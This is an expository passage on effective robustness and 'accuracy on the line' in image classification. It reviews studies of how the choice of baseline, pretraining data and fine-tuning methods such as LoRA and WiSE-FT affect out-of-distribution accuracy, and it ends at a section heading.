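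The argument explains why models fall roughly on a line, but not why the fit is as close as an R² of 0.996. It allows deviations of 5.5 points, which would be large in most studies of effective robustness. Experimenters also can't use it to predict which shifts will produce a line, because checking its conditions requires labelled OOD data and a set of trained models.

It does suggest a useful check for fine-tuning. Suppose a more accurate, fully fine-tuned model gets right every example that a PEFT model gets right, and the same holds between these models and the reference models. Then a mild shift cannot move the PEFT model far from the line. A large ρ would mean that the PEFT model is right on a substantial share of ID examples that more accurate models get wrong, or that the shift is not mild. Experimenters can count such examples from the models' predictions.

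### Shifts without a dependable line

The best-known case where OOD accuracy doesn't follow ID accuracy is Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset of tissue images from breast cancer patients. The task is to decide whether a small patch of tissue contains tumour. The OOD images come from a hospital absent from the training data, and hospitals stain and scan their samples differently. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95%.

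The variation in OOD accuracy remained after averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs, so chance differences between runs do not fully explain it. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Strong data augmentation, which trains the model on altered copies of its images, reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

Part of the explanation may be that images from one slide or hospital resemble each other. If a model fails on one, it will probably fail on many, so a test set with thousands of patches may behave like a much smaller one. Miller and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10 by making many altered copies of a few images. Reducing the variety of the test set in this way increased the variation in OOD accuracy much more than reducing the variety of the training set did. A confidence interval that treats every patch as independent would be too narrow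 on such data.

Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 is a more surprising exception, since it is one of the simplest shifts to describe. With noise of equal strength in all directions, the R² was only 0.44. The Gaussian model suggests this is because natural images vary much more in some directions than in others, so the noise changes the shape of their spread. To test this, Miller and colleagues added noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, and the R² rose to 0.93. The experiment supports the theory for this shift, but it does not explain why fog gives a close linear fit on the same images, or why all the corruptions gave closer fits on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

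The bend in the ImageNet-A results described above has a different cause. Both parts of the curve can be explained by different models making similar mistakes. A model weaker than ResNet-50 is seldom right where ResNet-50 is wrong, so its accuracy is close to zero on a test set made up of ResNet-50's errors. When a model is stronger than ResNet-50, almost all the additional images it classifies correctly are of the kind that the selection kept.

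Suppose that a network classifies 75% of images correctly and that a test set keeps only the other 25%. A stronger model that gets all the same images right, plus one more in every hundred, will score 4% on this test set. Each additional point of ID accuracy therefore adds four points of OOD accuracy. The slope on ImageNet-A is at least twice as steep, so this simple selection cannot fully explain it, but the example shows how a bend can come from the way a test set was built. The selection also puts ResNet-50 at a disadvantage, because it scores zero by construction. An equally accurate network that makes different mistakes would score higher, even if its training did nothing to make it more robust.

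### When higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy

On some datasets, OOD accuracy consistently falls as ID accuracy rises. This can happen when models rely on a feature, such as the background of a photograph, that predicts the label in the ID data but is misleading in the OOD data. The more a model relies on that feature, the higher its ID accuracy and the lower its OOD accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned many pretrained networks on many datasets and found no such trade-off. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argued in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that studies of this kind had missed it because of the models they examined.

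In their main experiment, Teney and colleagues took ten DenseNet-121 networks that the creators of the Camelyon17 dataset had trained on it from different random seeds, froze them, and retrained only the last layer of each. They did this for one to ten epochs with each of ten new seeds, which produced 1,000 models. For nearly all of the ten networks, longer training raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. However, the range of ID accuracies was narrow, and the pattern was sometimes visible only in enlarged plots.

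To cover a wider range, they also trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty that pushed the layers to rely on different features from one another. For these models, OOD accuracy, measured at the new hospital, first rose with ID accuracy and then fell.

When Teney and colleagues kept only the standard models trained for ten epochs and put all ten networks on one plot, the downward slopes disappeared because differences between the networks hid the trend within each one. The plot instead showed a vertical band, with similar ID accuracies and widely varying OOD accuracies, as Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

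When comparing fine-tuning methods, researchers often keep only the checkpoint with the highest in-distribution validation accuracy. This leaves one point per method and discards the checkpoints that could show a trade-off between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

Besides Camelyon17, Teney and colleagues tested five datasets and found inverse correlations of varying strength on four. The epoch with the best ID accuracy often didn't have the best OOD accuracy on Waterbirds (birds on land and water backgrounds) and on a dataset of research papers from different years. The paper also cites earlier language results, in which BERT models with different random seeds reach similar accuracy on MNLI but vary widely on HANS, a test for shortcuts in the same task. Results from another study it cites show an inverse pattern on three tests of whether one sentence follows from another,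 but a positive correlation on question answering, where the shifts were milder.

A small theoretical example in the paper shows how an inverse correlation between ID and OOD performance can arise even in linear regression. Some features have the same relation to the label in both distributions, while others equal the label plus noise, and the amount of noise differs between ID and OOD data. If the noise is small in the ID data, the regression learns to rely on these noisy features. If the noise is much larger in the OOD data, relying on them causes errors there. Adding another noisy feature can then lower the ID loss and raise the OOD loss.

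*Accuracy on the Line* reported Camelyon17 as an exception and did not claim that the correlation is always positive. The disagreement is mostly about advice. Miller and colleagues suggested that a strong correlation could let developers concentrate on one metric, whereas Teney and colleagues recommend tracking several, since nobody knows beforehand whether a new task has such a correlation. Teney and colleagues also concede that it is hard to estimate how common inverse correlations are. The trade-off on Camelyon17 is avoidable, because methods that use additional knowledge about the task exceed both the best ID and the best OOD accuracy in their experiments.

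### How memorising wrong labels can reverse the line

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that mislabelled training data can also produce a downward slope. They first looked at networks that had to decide whether a coloured handwritten digit was below five, where the colour was correlated with the correct answer. They changed some of the labels at random and trained each network until it fit every training label, including the wrong ones. For the OOD test, they removed the label noise and weakened the link between colour and label. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when there was little label noise in training, but with a lot of noise, one fell as the other rose.

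They repeated the experiment with a version of the satellite dataset in which object type was correlated with world region. This time they fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks, varying the learning rate, weight decay and width to produce more than 400 models.

| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Perfect | Positive |
| Noise with probability 0.5 | Perfect | Negative |
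| Noise with probability 0.5 | Incomplete | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |

The incomplete fits came from early stopping, stronger regularisation or narrower networks. Therefore, a correlation between region and label was not enough to reverse the line, and neither was label noise that the networks did not memorise.

For linear classifiers, Sanyal and colleagues explain this through nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the correct label. A model can memorise a wrong label only by giving weight to these features, since the relevant ones indicate the correct label. Their theorem assumes that the shift leaves the relevant features unchanged, that the nuisance weights are not too close to zero, that the shift on average moves the nuisance features in the direction opposite to those weights, and that the examples lie close enough to the boundary between the classes. The effects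 of many small changes then add up, so the probability of an error on the shifted data rises with the number of nuisance features the model uses.

More training data does not necessarily improve OOD accuracy. At a constant rate of label noise, a larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorise. In simulations with a linear model, enlarging a training set with noisy labels raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy.

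On data like these, a PEFT method might do better than full fine-tuning only because it has too few trainable parameters to memorise the wrong labels. That would still benefit the user. But full fine-tuning can also avoid memorising them if it is stopped early or regularised more strongly, which was enough in the satellite experiment to restore a positive relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. The comparison therefore still requires the full fine-tuning frontier. The experiment is also an extreme case, with a very high rate of label noise and a correlation that the researchers built in.

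### Do benchmarks with a strong line test for shortcuts?

Many people expect robust models to ignore spurious correlations, which help on ID data but do not hold elsewhere. If these correlations hurt OOD accuracy on common benchmarks, the models that exploit them best should not keep improving on both test sets. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of these benchmarks do not test for this problem.

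The paper calls a benchmark misspecified if relying on spurious features is not harmful under its shift. It derives conditions under which a shift does reveal such reliance. When they hold, the strong positive linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy disappears. A related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition, which is that non-causal correlations must reverse in the OOD data or become sufficiently weak compared with the noise.

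Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about the misspecification paper, illustrates the concern with X-ray images of collapsed lungs. Many of the patients in one dataset already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will be accurate on new images from hospitals where patients also tend to have tubes when they are X-rayed, but it will miss undiagnosed patients. A new test set in which most patients have tubes would not expose this fault, even if its images differed greatly in other ways.

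The researchers examined datasets from WILDS and from DomainBed, another collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, and found a strong linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on most of them. Their results on CivilComments, a set of comments from news sites, showed that spurious correlations are a concern for text as well. To test robustness to such correlations, they recommend choosing datasets without a strong linear relationship and not averaging results over datasets, since an average can hide the few where these correlations matter.

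In the satellite experiment of Sanyal and colleagues, models trained with clean labels had a positive line even though the training data contained a deliberate spurious correlation that the OOD data did not share. This is compatible with the earlier finding if the correlation changed too little between the two datasets to meet the conditions for a revealing test. But the experiment shows that a strong line is not evidence that the training data are free of spurious correlations, only that relying on them did not lower the models' OOD accuracy enough to reverse the trend.

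A line can also hide different trends within the same test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, introduced OODSelect, which searches an OOD test set for examples on which the usual correlation does not hold. On widely used benchmarks, it found subsets, some containing more than half of the test set, on which models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. A search for exceptions will tend to find some, much as the selection of images for ImageNet-A produced its bend. But this result is more than an artefact of the search, because the subsets are large and their examples have recognisable content in common.

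ρ remains valid on datasets such as ImageNetV2, where accuracy falls by more than ten points and a model that avoided the fall would be more useful. But these papers do limit what a ρ near zero can establish. Lester and colleagues hoped that frozen weights would keep a model from memorising word cues that work in only one dataset, a kind of spurious correlation. A benchmark on which those cues still work cannot test this. The shifts on which ρ is easiest to measure precisely may therefore be the least able to show this benefit of PEFT.

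### What ρ means when the line is weak, bent or downward

When the reference models fit the line weakly, ρ still measures a model's distance from their average trend, but a large value no longer distinguishes that model from ordinary ones. The reference models' typical distance from the line is √(1 − R²) times the overall spread of their OOD scores, on the scale used for the fit. This is 6% of the spread for ImageNetV2 (R² = 0.996), 68% for wildlife models trained from scratch (R² = 0.536), and 75% for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 (R² = 0.44).

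On Camelyon17, models with 95% ID accuracy differ by up to about 45 points in OOD accuracy. Wherever the baseline falls in that range, at least one of these ordinary models has a ρ more than 20 points from zero, so a fine-tuned model with a ρ of ten points would be unremarkable there. A useful report would give both R² and the spread of the reference models around the line in percentage points, because R² also depends on how widely their ID accuracies vary. The same spread produces a lower R² if all the reference models are about equally accurate.

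In the extreme case of a vertical band, all models have nearly the same ID accuracy, so there is no slope to estimate. An experimenter can then compare their OOD accuracies directly, without a correction. The difficulty is the variation between runs, so each method needs many seeds.

If the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy bends, a single straight line fitted to it will be too high at some ID accuracies and too low at others. Two ordinary models can then have different values of ρ just because one has higher ID accuracy, which is the difference ρ is supposed to remove when comparing fine-tuning methods. Fitting a curve or two joined lines can solve the problem if there are enough reference models on both sides of the bend.

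Even with the right curve, models need to be closely matched in ID accuracy where the curve is steep. Above the bend on ImageNet-A, each additional point of ID accuracy corresponds to at least eight points of OOD accuracy, so a half-point mismatch between two models changes the comparison by at least four points. Below the bend, almost every model scores near chance, and ρ provides little information about any of them.

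When the baseline slopes downward, it predicts higher OOD accuracy for a model with lower ID accuracy. A method that fits less then has a positive τ and a ρ of zero. Its OOD accuracy is higher than that of full fine-tuning, but any other way of fitting less should bring the same improvement.

Measuring effective robustness (ρ) correctly requires the right baseline, as an invented example shows. Suppose that full fine-tuning of a network passes through 85% ID and 75% OOD accuracy and ends at 90% and 70%, while LoRA ends at 85% and 75%. Relative to a baseline fitted to the checkpoints of full fine-tuning, LoRA has a ρ of zero. Its τ, the difference in OOD accuracy from the final fully fine-tuned model, is +5 points. If a researcher instead fits the baseline to the final versions of many different networks, it might slope upward, predicting 70% OOD accuracy at 90% ID accuracy and 66% at 85%.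 LoRA would then have a ρ of +9 points.

Both calculations are correct, but they use different baselines. The +9 compares LoRA with fully trained networks of other kinds, while the zero compares it with the same network at an earlier stage of full fine-tuning. Only the second comparison is relevant to whether LoRA itself adds robustness. Teney and colleagues likewise found downward trends on Camelyon17 that were visible within a network but hidden when they combined several. A high R² across different networks therefore does not guarantee that one network will follow the same line during fine-tuning.

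## Which models should set the baseline?

In the last example, the LoRA model's ρ was either zero or +9 points, depending only on the reference models. Someone comparing fine-tuning methods can choose from several kinds of reference model, and ρ measures something different with each. In the table, a checkpoint is the saved pretrained network from which fine-tuning starts.

| Reference models | What a positive ρ means for a PEFT model |
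|---|---|
| Models trained from scratch on the fine-tuning data | Pretraining and PEFT together give higher OOD accuracy than training on the task's data alone gives at that ID accuracy |
| Many different pretrained networks, all fully fine-tuned | The model beats a typical fully fine-tuned network at that ID accuracy, because of its method or its checkpoint |
| Full fine-tuning runs from the PEFT model's own checkpoint | The model beats full fine-tuning of the same network at that ID accuracy |

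Models trained from scratch are the right baseline for deciding whether to use a pretrained network at all. A baseline of many kinds of fully fine-tuned networks helps a user choose among finished models, regardless of why they perform well. Only a baseline of models fully fine-tuned from the same checkpoint isolates the effect of the fine-tuning method.

### How PEFT can get the credit for pretraining

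Problems can arise with the wildlife photographs, where pretrained networks follow a separate line. Miller and colleagues found that this line gives higher OOD scores at the same ID score than the line for networks trained from scratch. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes one pretrained network on such a dataset in two ways.

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | ρ, models from scratch | ρ, many fine-tuned networks | ρ, same checkpoint |
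|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 75% | 60% | +10 | +1 | 0 |
| LoRA | 72% | 58% | +10 | +1 | 0 |

LoRA and full fine-tuning both score ten points above models trained from scratch because of pretraining. A paper that reported only LoRA's ten points would make LoRA look very robust. The one point in the next column arises because this network is slightly more robust than the average pretrained one. LoRA gains nothing over full fine-tuning runs that start from the same checkpoint.

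On the satellite images, pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch fall on the same line, so the same mistake would not affect the result. LoRA's ρ would be about zero against either group. A researcher who used models trained from scratch as the baseline for both datasets might then conclude that LoRA protects against new cameras but not against later years, although it had given no protection in either case.

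Miller and colleagues offer a conjecture, which they did not test, about why the two datasets differ. ImageNet contains photographs from many viewpoints, so pretraining on it may teach a network to recognise animals from angles that the cameras in the wildlife training set never captured. That ability is less useful for satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

### Which pretraining data move the line

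Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues, in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023), studied which properties of pretraining produce the separate line on the wildlife photographs. They pretrained several kinds of image network on altered datasets, fully fine-tuned them on the wildlife task and compared the resulting lines. They scored the networks by macro F1, which averages F1 over the 182 species so that rare animals count as much as common ones.

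The amount of pretraining data mattered most. Fine-tuned networks that had been pretrained on 5,000 ImageNet images were about as robust as networks trained from scratch. Pretraining on 25,000 images made them much more robust, even though the fine-tuning set was far larger, at about 129,000 images. More pretraining images increased robustness further.

The content of the pretraining images mattered surprisingly little. Although the task was to identify animals, pretraining on ImageNet's object classes gave roughly the same effective robustness as pretraining on its animal classes. Animals in the background of object photographs are unlikely to explain this, because only 1.1% of a reviewed sample of ImageNet images had labels from both groups. With the total fixed at 60,000 images, using more classes with fewer images per class made no difference. iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs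 labelled by species, did no better than ImageNet.

Coarser labels lowered the line, but pretraining with even five broad classes instead of ImageNet's 1,000 kept a clear advantage over training from scratch. Fractal images helped much less than photographs. Images generated by Stable Diffusion worked as well as real ones at 150,000 images and slightly worse at a million.

These results suggest that most ordinary pretrained networks will fall on a similar line for this task. Ramanujan and colleagues also fine-tuned several CLIP models, including some that OpenAI had pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs, and all of them fell on the same line as the ImageNet-pretrained networks. ImageNet has only about 1.3 million images, so the benefit of more data seems to level off. The fully fine-tuned networks are therefore a reasonable baseline here when a researcher cannot do many runs from one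 checkpoint. In a check of several architectures at different stages of fine-tuning, their distances from this line varied around zero with no trend.

But nearly all of this evidence comes from one task. In further tests on DomainNet, a set of images in different styles, pretraining produced a separate line for some pairs of styles but not others. Ramanujan and colleagues could not identify which property of a dataset determines this.

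### When pretraining can help

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* proposes such a property. The paper first compares 55 pretrained networks, all fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 78 trained on ImageNet from scratch. On ImageNetV2, the highest ρ of any pretrained network was 1.80 points, although the largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion image-text pairs. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the ImageNet classes, some of these networks had a substantial ρ.

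The proposed explanation is that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to inputs unlike any in the fine-tuning data, but does not correct biases within those data. The paper calls a shift out-of-support if it introduces inputs that the fine-tuning distribution could not reasonably have produced, such as night photographs after training on daytime ones. An in-support shift only changes how often familiar inputs occur, as when most cats in the training photographs are indoors and most dogs outdoors, but the test set reverses the pattern.

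A theorem about logistic regression makes the idea precise. Suppose all the training inputs lie in a subspace W of the input space, and the training loss has a minimum.

1. The gradient of the loss on an example with input x is a multiple of x, so gradient descent can change the weights only along directions in W.
2. Within W, the loss has a single minimum, which training reaches from any starting point if the learning rate is suitable.
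3. In directions perpendicular to W, the weights keep their initial values.

The final weights are therefore

ŵ = w\* + P w₀

where w\* depends only on the training data, w₀ is the starting point and P projects onto the directions perpendicular to W. If one coordinate measures darkness and is zero in every daytime photograph, training never changes its weight. Pretraining may have given that weight a useful value, which will show on night photographs. On new daytime photographs, the starting point makes no difference once training has converged.

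The theorem implies that, in this linear setting, PEFT would add no protection by freezing the weights in the unfamiliar directions, because full fine-tuning already preserves everything pretraining contributed there. The result does not carry over directly to deep networks, which use the same weights for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so training on familiar inputs can change the response to unfamiliar ones.

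To test the idea on deep networks, the researchers built four shifts from ImageNet. Two were in-support. In the first, a colour tint matched the class in half the training images but was random in the test images. In the second, classes that were common in training were rare in the test set, and vice versa. The other two shifts were out-of-support. One used tints that appeared only in the test images, and the other turned the test images upside down. Fully fine-tuned networks had a ρ close to zero on the in-support shifts and a significant ρ on the out-of-support ones.

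Real shifts mix the two kinds, so the researchers trained a classifier to tell ImageNet images from those of each shifted test set. They used it to separate familiar images, which could pass for ImageNet, from unfamiliar ones. In both ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, pretrained networks had a much higher ρ on the unfamiliar images, even after the researchers reweighted those images to match the others in difficulty. The familiar part of ImageNet-Sketch has only 162 images, though, so each model's accuracy on it is uncertain by up to about eight points either way.

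On ImageNetV2, ρ was low on both parts. The paper suggests that this replica looks so much like ImageNet that the lower accuracy comes from harder images, which pretraining does not make easier. A ρ near zero on ImageNetV2 is therefore weak evidence that a fine-tuning method has lost the benefits of pretraining, because pretraining may have helped little on that test set in the first place.

The rule has exceptions. When 90% of the training images had the tint of their class, pretrained networks showed some effective robustness on the in-support tint shift, perhaps because they learned more from the few images that broke the pattern. Pretraining can also do harm. The paper cites a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 that remained highly sensitive to tennis balls, a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10. If tennis balls appeared in the shifted images, such a network could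 fall below the line of models trained from scratch.

Whether pretraining adds effective robustness can depend on the checkpoint and the reference models, even on a single dataset. The ImageNet-pretrained networks had no separate line on the satellite images, but *Ask Your Distribution Shift* measured some effective robustness there for a CLIP network, relative to 100 networks of a similar design trained from scratch. If a study finds no effect with one checkpoint, pretraining may still contribute to ρ with another on the same dataset.

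### When the models have seen different training data

So far, the ID test set has matched the reference models' training data, but with zero-shot models it doesn't. For instance, ImageNet is the usual ID test set for CLIP, which was trained on captioned images from the web. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that in such cases the choice of ID test set can determine which model looks robust.

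One comparison used ImageNetV2 as the OOD test set for 36 models trained on ImageNet and 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million image-text pairs. When the ID test set was ImageNet, the YFCC models generally had higher OOD accuracy than ImageNet models with the same ID accuracy. The order mostly reversed when the ID test set was drawn from YFCC. A model tends to score lower on an ID test set that doesn't match its training data, so the baseline predicts a lower OOD accuracy than it should, which raises the model's effective robustness, ρ.

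Shi and colleagues therefore control for accuracy on both test sets at once. If x is a model's accuracy on the first ID test set and y its accuracy on the second, their baseline is

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ logit(x) + w₂ logit(y) + b)

where expit is the inverse of the logit and least squares gives the values of w₁, w₂ and b. Effective robustness is then

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc₁(f), acc₂(f))

A baseline that uses both ImageNet and YFCC accuracy is a plane on the logit scale instead of a line. If two models have the same ImageNet accuracy but different YFCC accuracies, the plane predicts logit OOD accuracies that differ by w₂ times the difference in logit(y), where y is YFCC accuracy and w₂ is the coefficient on logit(y). Under a baseline that uses only ImageNet accuracy, this difference appears as effective robustness.

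Fitting a plane requires models with many combinations of the two accuracies. Shi and colleagues trained them on subsets of each dataset and on mixtures of both. Neither YFCC nor LAION, another collection of image-text pairs, has class labels, so the team made the extra ID test sets by matching captions to ImageNet class names. The table gives the average ρ over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

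| Comparison | Models | ρ with ImageNet as the only ID test set | ρ with two ID test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | Trained on ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | CLIP models trained on YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | Trained on ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| ImageNet and LAION | CLIP models trained on LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

The apparent advantage of the CLIP models over the ImageNet models falls from 4.2 to 0.7 points for YFCC and from 11.0 points to zero for LAION. When Shi and colleagues tested ImageNet models on variants of CIFAR-10, the models' average ρ similarly fell from 2.58 to 0.04 points once the baseline included ImageNet accuracy.

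Some gains remained with the plane as the baseline. Shi and colleagues also tested CLIP models that they had not used to fit the plane. These models were trained on LAION and came from OpenCLIP, an open-source project. Their average ρ fell from 22.6 to 1.3 points, but on ImageNet-R it was still 7.5 points. The average was lower because ρ was negative on two of the other test sets.

CLIP models with a ρ of zero under this baseline still classify drawings better than ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy. The plane accounts for this advantage through the CLIP models' accuracy on the second ID test set, which reflects what they learned from other data. The advantage is no less valuable to a user who needs to classify drawings.

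This matters for fine-tuning because two methods can start from the same checkpoint and still differ in how much accuracy they keep on the pretraining data. The plane predicts higher OOD accuracy for the method that keeps more, which lowers its ρ. Shi and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned their LAION-trained CLIP models on ImageNet in the ordinary way and with WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models. With ImageNet as the only ID test set, the average ρ was −1.3 points for ordinary fine-tuning and 8.3 for WiSE-FT, a gap of 9.6 points. With both ID test sets, the averages were 2.0 and 4.7, a gap of 2.7 points.

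Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about WiSE-FT because it is unclear what the training distribution of an averaged model is. But the two baselines suit different purposes. If we hope that PEFT preserves what the model learned in pretraining, a baseline that controls for accuracy on the pretraining data subtracts part of the benefit we are studying. That baseline would be useful for testing whether PEFT does anything beyond preserving that accuracy.

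### Models with undisclosed training data

The two-test-set baseline requires knowing what data every model was trained on, which many developers do not publish. Without that information, researchers cannot build the second ID test set or be sure that the OOD test set is actually out of distribution for the model. Shi and colleagues raise the latter problem for large pretrained models in general.

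Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that web-scale datasets contain blur, compression artefacts and other distortions that older benchmarks use as shifts. High scores on those benchmarks may therefore show only that a model was trained on those distortions. Their benchmark uses six new kinds of distortion, designed to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web-scale data. This makes OOD results more trustworthy, but researchers still have to choose reference models, and the distortions are synthetic rather than natural shifts.

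*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a language model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, yet fail when the user's goals or the form of the interaction change. A language model's high ρ on a public benchmark is therefore hard to interpret, regardless of the fine-tuning method.

### What a shared checkpoint removes

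Comparing two methods from the same checkpoint avoids much of this difficulty, because both models have the same pretraining data, known or unknown. Let x be the ID accuracy of a fine-tuned model f. Its ρ relative to models trained from scratch splits into two parts:

ρ_scratch(f) = [acc_OOD(f) − β_same(x)] + [β_scratch-gap(x)], with β_scratch-gap(x) = β_same(x) − β_scratch(x)

β_same is the baseline from full fine-tuning of the same checkpoint, and β_scratch is the baseline from models trained from scratch. The first part is what the method adds to full fine-tuning, and the second is what the pretrained network contributes under either method. In the hypothetical wildlife example, all ten of LoRA's points come from the second part.

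When two methods have equal ID accuracy, the second part of ρ, the gap between the two baselines, is the same for both and cancels when their ρ values are subtracted. A shared checkpoint thus removes the effect of pretraining from the difference between the methods, but not from each method's ρ. A ρ of ten points for LoRA is therefore hard to interpret without the figure for full fine-tuning. If the ID accuracies differ, the gap cancels only if the two baselines are equally far apart at both accuracies.

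Comparisons still need to control for ID accuracy when the checkpoint is the same. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that OOD robustness closely tracked accuracy across full fine-tuning, linear probing and PEFT. The full fine-tuning runs in the baseline must also cover a wide enough range of settings. *Ask Your Distribution Shift* varied the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and number of epochs for one CLIP network that began as a zero-shot classifier. On the in-support tint shift, the settings with the best ID accuracy gave little effective robustness relative to a model trained from scratch. Low learning rates and short training gave substantially more, but generally lowered accuracy on both the ID and OOD test sets. A baseline made only from the most accurate runs would miss these models.

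A positive ρ at reduced accuracy is easy to produce. Miller and colleagues note that a model can rise above the line by guessing at random on some of its inputs. A classifier with 80% ID accuracy on the ImageNetV2 line of Andreassen and colleagues has a predicted OOD accuracy of 68.8%. If it guesses at random among the 1,000 classes on half of all images, its ID accuracy falls to about 40% and its OOD accuracy to about 34.4%. The line predicts an OOD accuracy of only 29.7% at that ID accuracy, so the classifier now has a ρ of 4.7 points.

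The checkpoint can also affect which method does best. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) compared how fine-tuning methods changed the robustness of several pretrained networks. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, WiSE-FT and Model Soup, which averages the weights of several fine-tuned models, consistently did best on realistic shifts. For networks pretrained on LAION-2B and for OpenAI's CLIP models, linear probing did best. Subtracting the result for full fine-tuning of the same checkpoint gives a fair comparison for that checkpoint, but a general claim about PEFT requires repeating the comparison on several checkpoints.

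## What happens to effective robustness while a pretrained model is fine-tuned?

A network trained from scratch usually stays close to the baseline throughout training, so stopping it early lowers its accuracy but leaves ρ near zero. But when Andreassen and colleagues measured ρ after every epoch of fine-tuning pretrained networks in 2021, they found that it rises, peaks and then fades as a network approaches its final accuracy. A pretrained model can therefore have a positive ρ just because its training stopped early.

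### Effective robustness epoch by epoch

Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned six ImageNet-pretrained networks, from AlexNet to a Wide ResNet, on CIFAR-10 and measured OOD accuracy on its replica CIFAR-10.1. They also fine-tuned several larger networks on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. These were Big Transfer (BiT) models pretrained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images. In both sets of experiments, pretrained networks reached a high ρ partway through fine-tuning. Networks that started from random weights had no significant ρ at any point.

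By the end of training, effective robustness had almost vanished on ImageNetV2, where the largest BiT model finished about one point above the line. The same model kept clearly positive effective robustness on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Andreassen and colleagues could not explain the difference, but it fits the later proposal that pretraining mainly helps with unfamiliar kinds of image, because ImageNetV2 closely resembles ImageNet.

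*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) reports that a zero-shot CLIP model has 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet and 70.1% on ImageNetV2. The ImageNetV2 line of Andreassen and colleagues predicts 64.2%, so ρ is 5.9 points. Linear probing on ImageNet raises the two accuracies to 85.4% and 75.9% but reduces ρ to 0.1 points. Andreassen and colleagues also applied a BiT model to ImageNet without fine-tuning, by mapping JFT's labels to ImageNet's, and found that it had about as much effective robustness as zero-shot CLIP.

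In their ImageNet experiments, Andreassen and colleagues trained only the final layer of the pretrained BiT models, and ρ still declined. Freezing most of a network is therefore not enough to preserve effective robustness. The frozen features may contain the information needed to classify shifted images, but a final layer trained only on ImageNet may not use it well.

In these experiments, ID and OOD accuracy both kept rising while effective robustness (ρ) declined, because OOD accuracy rose more slowly than the line predicts. Stopping when ρ peaked would have given a model with higher effective robustness but lower accuracy on both test sets than further fine-tuning produced.

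### Why there is a peak

Part of the peak comes from how ρ is defined. The new final layer usually starts with random weights, so the network begins near chance on both test sets, with ρ about zero. After that, ρ is limited by the distance between the baseline and perfect robustness (equal accuracy on both test sets). On the ImageNetV2 line, this distance is 2.5 points at 10% ID accuracy, 12.9 at 60% and 7.7 at 90%. ρ would therefore rise and then fall even for a model that lost no accuracy under the shift.

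Andreassen and colleagues therefore also expressed ρ as a share of this distance. The peak disappeared, and the share mostly declined during fine-tuning. This suggests that fine-tuning starts to erode the robustness gained from pretraining early in the process, and that nothing special happens to the network when ρ peaks.

These models' predictions also change during fine-tuning. Every reference model misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test images, but a BiT model at its peak effective robustness got 237 of them right, about a tenth. These images came from 198 classes and had no visible pattern. The BiT model was also unusually often right where more accurate models were wrong. If their mistakes had been a subset of its own, it would have stayed near the line. Once it had converged, its mistakes were much more like those of the reference models.

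### Attempts to keep effective robustness at high accuracy

Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to keep ρ high while still reaching high ID accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first was a replay buffer, which mixes images from the pretraining dataset into fine-tuning. Without replay, the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39% by the time the network reached 92% on CIFAR-10. Replay left ImageNet accuracy at 63% at the end of fine-tuning but did not help keep ρ higher. A PEFT method that forgets less of its pretraining task will therefore not necessarily be more robust on a shifted version of the new task.

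They also kept the pretrained final layer, by mapping CIFAR-10 classes to ImageNet classes, and penalised changes to it. A weak penalty did not improve effective robustness, and a strong one kept the model from reaching high ID accuracy. Training on only the 5,000 hardest images raised effective robustness but lowered final accuracy. When they started with the full training set and gradually removed the easy images, the model reached high accuracy but lost its effective robustness as before.

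### Learning rates and weight interpolation with CLIP

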